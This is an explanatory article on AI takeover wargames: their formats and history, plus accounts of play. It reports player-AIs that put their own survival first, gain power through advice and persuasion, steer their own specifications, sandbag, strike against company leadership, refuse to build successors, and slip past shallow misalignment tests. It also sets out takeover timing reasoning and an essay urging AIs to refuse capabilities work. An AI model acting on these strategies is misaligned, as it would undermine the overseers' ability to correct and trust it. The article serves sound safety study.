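# Wargaming AI takeover: how players behave and where the games are unrealistic

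## What is an AI takeover wargame, and how is one run?

In an AI takeover wargame, people act out a future where artificial intelligence (AI) becomes more capable than humans. One player may be the president of the United States, another the head of the leading AI company, and another the Chinese government. In some versions, someone plays the AI. Players decide what their characters do, and those decisions usually shape what everyone faces next. Researchers have run such games since 2018, and officials, think-tank analysts and staff of leading AI laboratories have taken part.

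Much of the vocabulary comes from soldiers and emergency planners. In the broad sense, a wargame is any exercise in which people in opposing or different roles make decisions that affect what happens next. It need not involve a war. A tabletop exercise is a wargame played by discussion around a table, without troops, machines or a physical simulation. Emergency services hold them too. *Tabletop exercises*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, describes informal meetings in which a team talks through its members' roles in a crisis. The facilitator, or "game master", runs the game, presents events and keeps time. A large part of the job is adjudication, or deciding what a player's move leads to. If the player for China orders the theft of an American AI model, the facilitator has to decide whether the theft succeeds, and can use a written rule, dice or judgement.

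Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, a report from the think tank RAND, write that some people mean an AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a human, while others stress how fast such an AI could go on to reach superhuman levels. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at almost every mental task. An AI is aligned if its goals fit what its developers or humanity want, and misaligned if they conflict with it. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that AGIs could develop misaligned goals in training and learn to deceive their trainers because deception earns a higher reward.

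An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot reverse. A warning shot is a visible incident caused by AI that falls short of catastrophe but could prompt people to act. They might agree to a pause, meaning a halt to the development of more capable AI.

### Why people play out events that have never happened

Nobody has dealt with a superintelligence, so there are no past cases to study or experienced people to consult. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) lists five conditions, drawn from earlier work, under which role-play suits a problem. The first three are that (1) outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several parties, (2) the parties' options are ambiguous or poorly known, and (3) many complex organisations may have to work together. The fourth is that large changes are expected, since forecasters can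 extrapolate small ones from past cases. The fifth is that the decision-makers are in conflict, because opposition pushes players toward ideas they would not have had on their own. A race between states and companies to build powerful AI meets all five conditions.

The case for acting a situation out, instead of thinking it through alone, rests partly on experiments. Avin and colleagues cite work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who asked experts and novices to forecast the decisions in a conflict by imagining themselves in the parties' positions. Both groups did badly, while people who played the roles and interacted with one another came much closer to what the real parties decided. But those conflicts were between humans and had known outcomes to check the forecasts against, and neither is true of a game about superintelligence.

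Smith and colleagues give a more practical reason for wargaming. They doubt that the US government can deal with AGI mainly through policy made in advance, and expect it to make policy in response to particular crises. Officials can still rehearse those crises in a game. If players try to use something they do not have, officials could consider preparing it now.

Others want help with prediction. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional history of the arrival of superhuman AI. They compare predicting that arrival to predicting how a third world war would go if it broke out in 2027, except that it is even less like any past case. They still think it is worth trying, just as it is worth it for the US military to game out a conflict over Taiwan.

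War Room's *Back to the Basics in Wargaming* describes a *Scientific American* correspondent who watched officers play wargames at the US Army War College in 1914. The correspondent thought the word "game" was misleading because the officers did not care who won. They were there "to profit by the very mistakes made".

These purposes lead to different design choices. Invented rules are fine in a game meant for teaching, as long as players leave worried about the right things, but in a game meant for forecasting, each one is a possible source of error.

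### A short history

Avin and colleagues trace serious wargames to Prussia in the late eighteenth century. In the original games, two teams fought over a well-defined territory, the board. Later designers added diplomacy, nuclear escalation and cyber operations. As late as 2020, Avin and colleagues wrote that role-play had not been used in the academic study of AI's future.

Their own series began in 2017, when Shahar Avin, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, visited the Future of Humanity Institute, a research institute in Oxford, and joined a role-play about the future of AI with three participants. The role-play "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. From 2018 Avin and others developed free-form games of their own, and by 2020 they had held more than 30 events, each with 3 to 70 people.

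Players in these early games chose their own roles and could try anything they could think of and had time for. They launched research projects, lobbied governments, poached one another's researchers, and spied. A game ran for four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. In each turn, players negotiated, then took private and public actions. The facilitator told them the results, partly in an update on the state of the world at the start of the next turn. Avin and colleagues wanted players to be realistic but not timid, so they gave them the rule of thumb that about one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10% chance of happening.

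In one such game, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It ended with an update for the year 2035. Unemployment was 17.1%, and a universal basic income and other services kept most people content. The *New York Times* had confirmed from several sources that somebody had developed AGI. The sources' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%. After the last turn of a game, the players learned whatever had stayed hidden and could dispute the facilitator's rulings.

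Without written rules, the result of an action depended on the facilitator's view of how AI and politics work. The games also differed so much that Avin and colleagues found it hard to see patterns across them. They therefore built a version with fixed roles and a fixed system for AI research, which became Intelligence Rising. The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay has overseen it since 2022. CSER lists five versions for different audiences, including an online game, an educational board game and a free-form role-play for large groups.

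In May 2023, *The Treacherous Turn is finished!* (Kokotajlo, 2023) announced a different sort of game, a tabletop role-playing game in which the players jointly act as a single misaligned AI in the modern world. The game master plays the humans who try to stop it. The Treacherous Turn started as a project that Daniel Kokotajlo mentored at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people new to the field, and a larger team then expanded it. The team wrote a four-chapter rulebook and built a web tool that tracks the AI's upgrades and schemes, in-game time and dice rolls.

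Beginners start with a scenario called *A Game Called Reality*. The players take the role of an AI that was made to play games and must now maximise its score in an unfamiliar kind of game, where the score is expressions of human happiness. An AI could produce the expressions without the happiness, so the scenario also teaches players about misalignment. The AI starts in a stage called "Confinement". According to *The Treacherous Turn*'s page, the AI specialises in physical, agentic and epistemic theory but has no digital theory, although many of the obstacles it faces are digital.

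Kokotajlo recommended the game as a way to "red team" AI safety, or look for weak points by thinking like an attacker. But in a reply under the announcement, the team said they had optimised the game almost entirely for fun, because they knew a dull game would be useless.

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, now leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group. In its exercise, the AI is one of the roles, alongside governments and companies. While *AI 2027* was still in preparation, the group described its two draft endings as a very tentative best guess, "informed by what tends to happen in the exercises we've run". The scenario, published in April 2025, drew on about 25 exercises. Later that year, in a fundraising appeal, the AI Futures Project (2025) put the total at about 35 and said that demand had spread only by word of mouth.

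Others have since borrowed or reinvented the format. Sentient Futures, a group concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, ran the AI Futures exercise once unchanged and then rewrote it. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw and played governments, AI companies, meat producers, funders and advocates in four rounds over three hours (Sentient Futures, *AGI animals wargame*, 2025).

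In The Endgame, which D. Scott Phoenix designed for about 40 players and three rounds, a team of three plays the AI. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* (2026), a game designer's critique, reports that playtesters were unsure whether that team represented a superintelligence with its own aims or humans abusing a powerful model whose safeguards they had broken. A facilitator has to settle this before the first move, because the other players need to know whether they are dealing with criminals or with an AI that nobody controls.

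RAND built a game around a government committee. Its Day After AGI series takes its method from older RAND exercises of the same name. In spring 2025 the researchers began four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Smith and colleagues published the after-action report, a written account of what the players did and said, in October. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* covers three sessions of a related kind.

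The AI Futures Project, Intelligence Rising and RAND exercises differ in almost every rule, including whether anyone plays the AI.

| | AI Futures Project | Intelligence Rising | RAND's Day After AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who plays the AI? | One player, sometimes two | Nobody; the teams develop it as a technology | Nobody; it appears in the briefings |
| Who decides outcomes? | The facilitator, with dice in doubtful cases | The game master, with dice | RAND's researchers, who write both turns beforehand |
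| How long is a game? | About five hours | About four hours | Two hours |
| What does it produce? | Experience for the players; material for scenarios such as *AI 2027* | Training for decision-makers; surveys and observations for research | An after-action report covering several runs |

### The AI Futures Project exercise

Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, took part in one of these games in 2025 and described it in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. About a dozen people sat around a conference table. The players acting as the president and the president's chief of staff sat opposite Adler, and the man to Adler's left played the entire AI safety field.

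*Why this former OpenAI researcher thinks it's time to start gaming out AI's future* (Goldman, 2025) lists the full cast. The American government roles cover the federal branches, the president and the chief of staff. Other roles represent the Chinese government and its AI companies, the government of Taiwan, NATO, the leading Western AI company, and the companies trailing it. The AI companies' internal safety teams are separate from outside safety organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models. The remaining roles cover the public, the press and the AI systems. All the players take part in the same conversation, whether they represent one person or many millions.

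Players talk, negotiate and plan, trying to do what their character would realistically do and drawing on their careers in AI or national security. The game has no board or points. A facilitator from the *AI 2027* team guides it, and each 30-minute round represents a few months. The session Adler attended lasted five hours, enough for at most ten rounds. Another participant, commenting on the critique of The Endgame, recalled more than six hours.

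The AI grows more capable from round to round, at the pace that *AI 2027* forecasts. Kokotajlo and colleagues express that pace as a multiplier on AI research. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress in one week with AI's help as it would have made in a week and a half without it. In their scenario the leading company reaches 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. At 3, a round that stands for three months contains nine months of ordinary progress. At 10 it would contain two and a half years, and the humans would still have half an hour to respond. (The multiplier covers better algorithms only. Growth in computing power, which supplies about half of current progress by the forecasters' reckoning, comes on top.)

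Players have to accept this schedule as an assumption. Its makers thought progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates had been somewhat later.

Before play begins, the AI player makes the alignment roll, a dice roll that sets the AI character's goals. The other players usually do not learn the result. The designers leave the goals to chance because they believe, as Adler does, that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, so the first powerful AIs might or might not share human values. Adler's roll fell in between. The character was not evil, but it was to put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity if the two conflicted.

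Dice are also rolled when a player attempts something whose result is unclear, but most of the game doesn't need them. If the company's player decides to release a model, it is released without a roll, and the other players have to deal with the consequences.

### One round as an example

The events in the following round are invented, but the set-up comes from *AI 2027* and the procedure from Adler's and Goldman's accounts.

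The facilitator opens by announcing that it is January 2027. OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional leading company, has a model called Agent-2 that triples the speed of the company's research. Its safety team has found that Agent-2 might be able to hack into other servers, copy itself and avoid detection if it escaped, but the team's tests cannot show whether it would try to. China's best laboratory is some months behind and has far less computing power.

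The AI player listens to all this with the instruction on a private card in mind. Suppose the instruction is the same as Adler's: help humanity, unless your own survival is at stake.

Then the players start talking, in several conversations at once. OpenBrain's chief executive wants to put Agent-2 to work on its successor straight away, while the safety team asks for a month of tests first. The president asks the AI what superintelligence would mean for the country, much as other characters asked Adler for advice on the subject. The AI player can answer this honestly, because doing so doesn't conflict with the character's goals. The next question, whether OpenBrain should keep Agent-2 running unchanged or retrain it, is awkward for an AI that values its own survival, and the president doesn't know that the AI has a stake in the answer.

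The player for China decides to steal Agent-2's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, which would let China run its own copy of the AI.

When the half hour ends, the facilitator works out what happened. The chief executive's decision to overrule the safety team needs no dice roll, because a chief executive has the power to do that. The theft could succeed or fail, so the facilitator has someone roll for it. Suppose the roll succeeds. The facilitator then moves the calendar forward a few months and announces that Agent-2 has helped train a stronger AI and that a copy of Agent-2 is running in China.

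That last event may also change who is playing. In Adler's game, a second AI player joined as a surprise, playing a rogue AI held by the Chinese government. The next round starts with two AI characters, both more capable than before, and the same humans.

### Intelligence Rising

Players in Intelligence Rising form teams, and the exercise looks much more like a tabletop game. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) shows people around a table scattered with cards and dice. A standard session has four to twelve players and takes about four hours, including introductions and a closing discussion. Each round represents two years, so a session often covers ten to fourteen years.

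*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that introduce players to the rules, lists four playable actors: the United States, China, Tencent and Alphabet. In the version that Avin and colleagues described in 2020, eight people played these actors in pairs, and nobody played the AI. Each country's pair played its president and its defence minister or secretary, and each company's pair played its chief executive and the head of its AI laboratory.

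Every team has four kinds of power. Hard power is for military action, and soft power is for shaping opinion, attracting talent and influencing laws. Cyber power lets a team hack others or defend itself. The fourth is a budget, which buys more of everything. A team takes two actions per round and must announce at least one of them, so it can keep one secret. A round usually lasts half an hour. In the first round, the teams spend ten minutes in their "headquarters" agreeing on a strategy.

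Besides taking its two actions, each team must assign all its AI talent (its researchers) every round. Talent can go into new basic technologies or into uses for the ones a team already has. The technologies form a tree, in which a team has to develop the earlier ones before it can try for the later ones. In the slides' example from the language branch, a team that develops a general language model can write a paper on it to gain one point of talent, turn it into a text-completion product to gain one point of budget, or turn it into automated propaganda to gain one point of soft power. Each round, teams therefore choose between benefiting from the technologies they have and working toward more powerful AI.

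The game master rolls several six-sided dice to decide whether an attempt works. Each 5 or 6 counts as a success, so a single die succeeds one time in three. In the 2020 version, each unit of talent on a research project was worth one die. If one success is enough for a project, a team that commits *n* units succeeds with probability 1 − (2/3)^*n*, which is 33% with one unit, 70% with three and 87% with five. Concentrating talent on one breakthrough makes it likely to succeed, but leaves everything else undone for two years of game time.

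A team wins by raising one of its powers three points above the next highest and keeping it there for a full turn, or by safely developing a transformative technology. The slides give this technology as AGI or comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a broad set of specialised systems that together do what an AGI would do. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if anyone develops a transformative technology without sufficient safety measures.

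The game is designed around the shared defeat. A team can act carefully for the whole session and still lose because a rival that was ahead took a shortcut on safety. It can try to prevent that by negotiating, sharing what it knows, sabotaging the rival or finishing first, but several of those moves make the rival more likely to hurry. This rule is the game's only source of danger from AI, so players don't have to invent a misaligned AI's plans and facilitators don't have to judge how clever those plans are.

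CSER presents the game both as a training workshop, meant to make radical change from AI feel plausible to people in government and business, and as a way to study how they think. Players fill in surveys before and after, and facilitators observe and assess the session. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on facilitators' observations of 43 games over four years.

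### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

RAND's researchers cut down the format so that busy officials could take part. A session lasts two hours, has ten to sixteen participants and requires no preparation. In the four runs of Robot Insurgency, participants played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis. The facilitator played the National Security Advisor, who convenes the meeting. Two of the four groups included current or former senior officials in roles they knew first-hand. Other players were civil servants, military officers and analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

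Smith and colleagues ask players for only light role-play. A player represents the interests of, say, the Treasury, without imitating any past or present secretary. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, but unless the scenario specifies a change, the world is the same as on the day of the exercise, including its politics and the weaknesses in its computer systems.

The session has two turns. In the first, a subject-matter expert briefs the committee using intelligence reports and public information, and takes questions. The facilitator then leads the players through their objectives, the courses of action their fictional staffs have prepared, and the possible consequences of each. The players must agree on a recommendation to the president. The Robot Insurgency scenario opens with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has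 killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted much of the country. Other nations report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

Turn two takes place a week later and usually brings worse news. In Robot Insurgency, the committee learns that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. They have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. In the European sessions, the second turn introduced a rival AI model that was as capable as the first, with few safety constraints and weights that anyone could download. This removed the leverage governments had in turn one. At the end, the facilitator asks the players to look back at their first decisions. Some groups also "backcast", working backwards from the crisis to what could have prevented it.

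Because RAND writes both turns in advance, there is next to nothing to adjudicate. A committee that wants to retaliate against China in turn one and a committee that wants to telephone Beijing receive the same briefing in turn two. This stretches the definition of a wargame, since the players' decisions do not alter what comes next, and they never find out whether their plan would have worked. In return, the researchers can put nearly the same problem to different groups and compare the answers. (They made small changes to the scenario between runs.)

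Notetakers record what the players discuss and what the discussion implies they lack. Analysts then go through the notes from all the runs and list the questions that the players' decisions depended on, the capabilities the players wished the government had, and the ready-made response plans, or "playbooks", they wanted to have on hand. These lists make up most of the after-action report.

In Robot Insurgency, the AI agents appear only in the briefing. They make no demands and answer no messages, and the committee has to choose a response without knowing their goals.

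## What do people do when they play the AI?

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, a player has to act as the AI for hours. RAND's exercise and Intelligence Rising have no AI player, so nearly all the evidence on how people play the role comes from the AI Futures Project's game. That evidence is informal, since it consists of a few players' write-ups of their games and a paragraph or two from others in online discussions. When a reader of one such discussion asked whether anybody kept a repository of these stories, the reply gave another story but didn't point to a repository.

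### Steven Adler's afternoon as a rogue AI

Steven Adler described playing the AI in the newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI*, in an account subtitled "My afternoon as a rogue artificial intelligence". A dice roll determined that his character would do right by humanity unless its own survival was at stake. The AI would then put itself first, but the player had to judge when its survival was at stake. A nervous player could see a threat in every proposal to retrain the model, while a more relaxed one might play several rounds as a loyal assistant.

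The players who came for advice about superintelligence were asking a character whose own survival might depend on what they did with the answer. Goldman reports that Adler recounted these awkward conversations with some humour. Whatever Adler was planning, the character did not have to scheme for access to powerful people. (A real superintelligence would probably have had better plans, Adler writes.)

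After the game with a second, Chinese-held AI, Adler thought that a power struggle among several AIs, in contact with one another and each trying to win, might be a bigger problem than the one between humans and AI. So he thought it very important to know how directly AI systems can communicate. He wanted humans to monitor the messages between them, since agents with internet access and permission to work together might begin to collude.

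Rivalry and collusion are different problems. If an American AI and a Chinese AI are rivals, each has a reason to expose the other, and a government might learn something by listening to both. If they collude, each government gets bad advice from an adviser it trusts, and nobody contradicts it. Reading the AIs' messages would help a good deal against collusion, but it would do less to stop each government from handing more decisions to its own AI because the other side has one.

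Adler's main safeguard is meant to work whichever of these happens. It comes from how cybersecurity staff handle insider threats, people whose access and knowledge would let them harm their own organisation. Security staff can't ensure that every insider is loyal, so they build structures that prevent a disloyal one from doing serious damage. For AI, that would mean having practical ways to contain, supervise, restrict or shut down a system even if it resists.

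The idea that AIs will mainly fight each other comes partly from how the game was set up. The organisers cast two people as rival AIs, and people in opposing roles tend to compete. Other runs have gone differently. Many of these games end with one person taking over the world, according to the description of *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI*, a podcast interview with Kokotajlo.

AI agents were soon in direct contact with each other. *AI as Strategist* (Mazarr, 2026) describes Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, seven months after Adler's post. Some of the participants were people pretending to be agents, but many of the exchanges were authentic. Swapping suggestions on a forum is still far from a struggle for power, and Adler's worry applies more to channels that nobody reads than to a forum that humans can read.

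### The adviser in "Optimal China"

A variant called "Optimal China", in which China took the danger of AI seriously and the AIs still won easily, gave the AI player a more complicated character. The player drew the AI's goals from a range that included aligned goals, misaligned goals and mixtures. The result was an AI that wanted power very much but had some ethical limits. It also wanted to follow its specification, the document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. The group used OpenAI's specification of the time as a reference. (One participant described the game under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids revealing who took part, so the AI player is anonymous.)

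An AI with this character has to gain power without doing anything its ethics or its specification forbids, and giving advice is a very good way to do that. In the games, once AIs passed a certain level of capability, every strategically important person had to have an AI adviser. The AI could then use any conflict between humans to advance its own goals. If two factions in a company are fighting, for instance, both will want help, and the AI can favour whichever one will leave it with more freedom. The participant concluded that an AI can effectively take over by persuasion quite early, when it is very good at persuading people but not yet superhuman, but was unsure whether real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the games.

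The participant also saw how persuasion could undo a safeguard. Suppose an AI has goals its developer would not want, but it obeys its specification and is corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it. If the people writing the next version of the specification take the AI's advice, it could persuade them to move the text toward its own values. It could then pursue those values by following the new specification, without ever having disobeyed anyone. The participant therefore leaned toward a broader form of corrigibility, in which an AI also avoids gaining undue influence over its users.

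The American companies in the game tested their AI for misalignment but missed it, because they mainly checked for egregious actions that this AI would not have taken. Tests for power-seeking or persuasion would have been more useful, but the participant knew of no good ones and attributed this to the difficulty of constructing the environments. A tester can check for egregious acts by leaving something forbidden within reach and watching what the model does. Catching a model that gains power by giving good advice is harder, because the test needs people with real power, a long series of decisions, and some way to tell influence from help. This part of the game depended on what the players thought a company would test for, so it is weak evidence about what real tests would miss. Still, any company that tests only for flagrant misconduct would have the same gap in its testing.

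In the AI player's version of the specification, the AI's first priority was principles such as human rights, and its second was to obey the system prompt, the standing instructions that whoever runs a model gives it before any conversation begins. This became important when a power struggle broke out inside an American laboratory, because a faction that physically controlled the computers could rewrite the prompt and give the AI new orders without retraining it. The AI player also treated copies with different system prompts as separate characters, and they frequently came into conflict.

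### How many AIs are there?

Those quarrelling copies started an argument about how many AIs a game should contain. One reader of the participant's account thought a handful was far too few. The reader expected future AIs to get many of their goals from their system prompts and the software around them, as today's models do, with training and the specification mostly setting limits. Two copies of one model with different instructions would then be equally intelligent AIs with different goals. The reader expected thousands or millions of such AIs, so a game with one to four would leave out most of their goals.

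Kokotajlo replied that the game had been about as decentralised as the reader wanted, with thousands or millions of factions that were similar in capability but very unequal in size. All the AIs in OpenAI's data centres had essentially the same system prompt, with perhaps a few variants designed to work together toward the company's goals. That group made up 20% of all AIs at the start and at one point a bit more than half. The five largest factions controlled something like 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. Kokotajlo thought that, as a first approximation, a game can represent one to four AI factions plus a crowd of minor AIs, which can cause trouble and "shout warnings from the sidelines" but have no significant power.

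The participant added that the balance had shifted during play. In one phase the company kept its best model to itself, so a single AI with nearly half the world's computing power was far ahead of all the others. In another phase the public had access to the most advanced AIs. The public's AIs did not change the outcome, though the participant thought they could have if there had been a pause.

Kokotajlo's answer is persuasive for anything that takes computing power, such as research or running a large workforce of agents, but less so for warnings. A minor AI that notices what the major one is doing can tell a journalist without having a data centre. It only needs someone to believe it, and the players and facilitator decide whether anyone does. Having one person play every faction also creates a practical problem, because that player knows what each faction knows and may have a favourite.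 The factions then turn against each other only if the player decides they should, as the "Optimal China" player repeatedly did. In Adler's game, the second AI acted independently because a second person played it.

The number of AIs also matters for another reason. A commenter on David Manheim's essay *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* suggested that early takeover attempts suffer from a "winner's curse". If many AIs are weighing up their chances, the first to try will be the one that most overestimates them, and it will probably fail. A game with one careful AI player never produces this overconfident AI. A reply to the comment argued that the better developers get at catching such attempts, the more capable the first AI to get past them will be, and that a strategic AI would wait longer before trying.

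### AIs that refused to build their successors

Manheim's essay, written partly for AI systems, advises them not to help build more capable AI, and much of its argument appeals to their interests. Manheim argues that a model that does this work is building its replacement rather than improving itself, and that the company will discard the old model once it has the new one. The replacement may also not share the old model's goals, because the company will try to make each generation serve the company's aims and will probably fail.

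One group of players reached a similar conclusion. A commenter under the essay recalled that in "one of our tabletop exercises" all the AIs were misaligned and basically refused to "FOOM", or set off a rapid cycle of AI improving AI, because they did not think they could control the resulting superintelligences. Their goals were bad for humanity, but for the moment they wanted the same thing as the people calling for a pause.

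Several commenters doubted that real AIs would do the same. AIs face the same race that people do, and a misaligned one may reason that if it refuses, another company's AI will go ahead anyway. Training also favours AIs that believe whatever keeps them productive, for example that current alignment methods will work well enough on their successors. Another commenter replied that much of the race among people to build AI comes from uncertainty about the danger, and that AIs that think more clearly would be less uncertain and might also coordinate better.

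The most detailed objection was that an AI as good at research as a top human would not need to build a new AI with unfamiliar values. It could improve itself in careful steps and keep its values roughly intact, perhaps just by choosing new training material for itself. It would have a head start, because the method that produced it would be about the best available and would tend to produce similar AIs. Careful self-improvement is slower than reckless self-improvement, but the commenter guessed that a lead of a few months over competitors would be enough to stay ahead. If that is right, the players' refusal to build a stronger AI was a mistake by their own standards, because they treated building one as a single yes-or-no choice.

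Manheim concedes that a company can retry until an AI agrees, or punish it for refusing, and that the AIs may be no better than people at coordinating. One commenter pointed out that an irresponsible developer could force an AI to do the work by using safety methods meant to stop it from deliberately underperforming.

In a second game, described by a commenter who had heard about it from others, the Western AI was aligned, but the other players did not know that. Each time the Western powers tried to draw out its abilities, it declared that it was sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). This horrified the other Western players, who took it as proof of misalignment. After the game, the AI player explained the behaviour as "ensuring a smooth transition to a post-AGI world".

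From the outside, the aligned AI in this story and the misaligned AIs in the other one behaved in much the same way. If both kinds of AI are about equally likely to hold back, humans can't use that behavior to tell which kind they have. They might have learned something from the AI's openness, since an AI with bad intentions would usually hide its abilities without announcing it. But it is unclear from the story whether the AI character confessed to the humans or the player only announced the move to the table, which a real government would not hear.

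A participant in a third game described an American AI that went on strike. The Trump administration had taken over the company, and the AI refused to work on capabilities until people it trusted were in charge. It was still willing to sabotage China's progress. According to another comment, apparently about the same game, the AI cared about human flourishing, as its specification required, but did not trust the leadership to care about it too. The commenter did not think the game was realistic, because the AI had started with an optimistic mix of values.

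This AI may have had the best intentions of these AIs, and it was telling a company who should run it. Players who see that have to decide whether the AI is objecting on grounds of conscience or starting a takeover. They can't settle this from a good alignment roll, even if they learn the result.

### The role or the player?

The AIs in these games rarely attack early, and they tend to let humans come to depend on them. Much of this patience follows from the rules. Suppose an open bid for control has probability *p* of succeeding this round and *p′* next round, and humans have probability *q* of discovering or replacing the AI in between. Waiting is better whenever (1 − *q*)*p′* is greater than *p*. If the chance of success would double from 20% to 40%, an AI should wait unless it thinks humans have more than a 50% chance of stopping it first. Players know that the AI will be more capable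 next round, so almost anyone who thinks briefly about the role will wait.

The format makes waiting safer than it might really be. Adler described the character as "I", and as getting more capable from round to round. A real company would probably train a new model every few rounds, and the old one could not count on staying in use or on the new one having the same goals. Manheim thinks this problem should worry an AI most, and the players who refused to build successors had noticed it. A player who carries on as the next model with the same card doesn't face it.

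Not everyone who plays the AI is patient, either. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a game in which the AI "went conspicuously rogue" and gave the humans a very clear warning shot.

Helpfulness also seems to come with the role. The game is played through conversation, and other players ask the AI questions because it is the best-informed character. An AI with good goals will want to help, and even one with bad goals will help in order to gain trust. In a 2024 game that Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *AI 92 behind the curve*, the humans handed decisions to Jan Kulveit's AI, which did nothing to manipulate them beyond appearing helpful and aligned. Advice is also easier to resolve in play than a technical scheme. A busy facilitator has to rule quickly on whether an attempt to break into a computer system works, whereas persuading the president works as soon as the person playing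 the president agrees. This kind of format will tend to make persuasion look like the natural way for an AI to gain power.

The choice of allies reveals more about the player. An instruction to promote human flourishing doesn't require an AI to distrust a particular administration, and another player with the same card might have thought an aligned AI should obey the elected government. Similarly, misaligned AIs can side with humans against a future superintelligence, as the players who refused to build one in effect did, or with each other against the humans. One commenter under Manheim's essay argued that an AI facing replacement might prefer to side with people, because they are at least familiar and sometimes honour a debt, but a player with a lower opinion of people would choose the other side.

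Players also arrive with opinions about AI. In an April 2025 post, Adler argued that AI companies should monitor how they use their own AI internally and look for signs of deception. In another, published thirteen days before the account of the game, he warned that a survival instinct in AI would be dangerous. He then rolled a character with a survival instinct, and one of the lessons he drew from the game was that people should monitor what AIs send each other. He may well be right, but he already held a similar view before he played.

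Dealing the same card to several players in the same scenario would help separate the two influences, especially if some of the players had never read anything about AI risk. Another option is to replace the human player with a language model, though its training data also includes a great deal about AI risk. *Transcript of GPT-4 playing a rogue AGI in a Matrix Game* (Griffin and Riggs, 2024) records a game in which the model secretly played an escaped AI against six people.

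## What do people do when they play AI company leaders?

The person who plays the head of an AI company decides how much work to give the AI, how long to test it first, and whom to tell when a test goes badly. Most of the evidence on how people use that power comes from the game Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. An expert in structured questioning interviewed the game's three senior facilitators about what they had learned. The questions covered what decision-makers need to hear about the next ten years of AI, which storylines, strategies and behaviours recurred, and how running the games had changed the facilitators' own views.

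Three facilitators' recollections of 43 games give a fairly bleak picture. Races between teams destabilised the simulated world. Teams repeatedly negotiated international agreements, but challenges to those agreements were also a recurring theme. The interests of companies and countries were hard to align. Cybersecurity strongly affected who led in AI, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. The facilitators came to regard international cooperation as crucial for avoiding a catastrophe. Their recollections are better evidence that a behaviour recurs than of how often it does, and facilitators also decide what many of the moves lead to.

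Some of this follows from the rules. Each turn, all teams commit to their moves before they know what the others are doing, and the facilitator then resolves the moves together. A company that wants to honour an agreement therefore has to keep its researchers off the most powerful AI for two years of game time without knowing whether its rivals are doing the same.

The cap of two actions per round, which the designers intended as a limit on attention, favours companies over the governments that try to control them. Assigning researchers doesn't count as an action, so a company can start a dangerous project without using one, while a government has to use one to stop it. If the government has already used both actions on a crisis near Taiwan, it has to wait until the next round. Real governments also have limited attention, but they can usually do more than two things in two years.

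### The Singapore Agreement

One game shows how a company can come to break an agreement. Five people played it online, with Ross Gruetzemacher, the study's first author, as game master. Two played the United States, and one each played China, Tencent and Alphabet, Google's parent company. Gruetzemacher and three of the players each wrote about the game afterwards, and their accounts differ on who was to blame.

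The Alphabet player first worked out how the real company would think. Alphabet's main asset was its researchers, so in the first round it had them work on new capabilities and products, and spent part of its budget on hiring more. The China player then publicly pressed Alphabet and the United States to share their intellectual property, and warned that China would otherwise focus on raising its own AI capabilities. Alphabet spent another round rebuilding its budget before it shifted its research toward safety. It also advertised the change, hoping a reputation for responsibility would attract more talent.

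Meanwhile, the American players were pushing for a treaty. After six years of game time, all four teams accepted the Singapore Agreement, named after the voice channel where the players negotiated. The United States would police capabilities research at Alphabet, China would do the same at Tencent, and safety research would be public, but the agreement had no arbiter. The American players thought they had frozen the race, then realised that companies nobody was playing, such as OpenAI and Sony, would carry on as before. Alphabet and Tencent used their soft power to urge other companies to stop, but some didn't.

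The China player had asked for that role. Most of the others came from AI Safety Camp, and the China player expected them to be "nerdy and kind people" who would want a happy ending even while playing hard-headed politicians. The China player planned to seem amenable in the negotiations while secretly building up cyber power. When the Americans asked for a revised draft of the treaty, the China player left out a line that committed China to stop hacking and give up a point of cyber power. The American player had to sign in a hurry and didn't notice.

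China was soon close to winning the game through cyber power. One of the American players told Alphabet that the United States would ignore research on autonomous cyber weapons, which the agreement forbade. The Alphabet player used the opportunity to pursue something more ambitious, human-level decision-making, which was a step toward AGI. Other companies seemed to be getting closer to transformative AI, and the player reasoned that if someone was going to build it, it should be Alphabet, which had the most talent and had done the most safety research.

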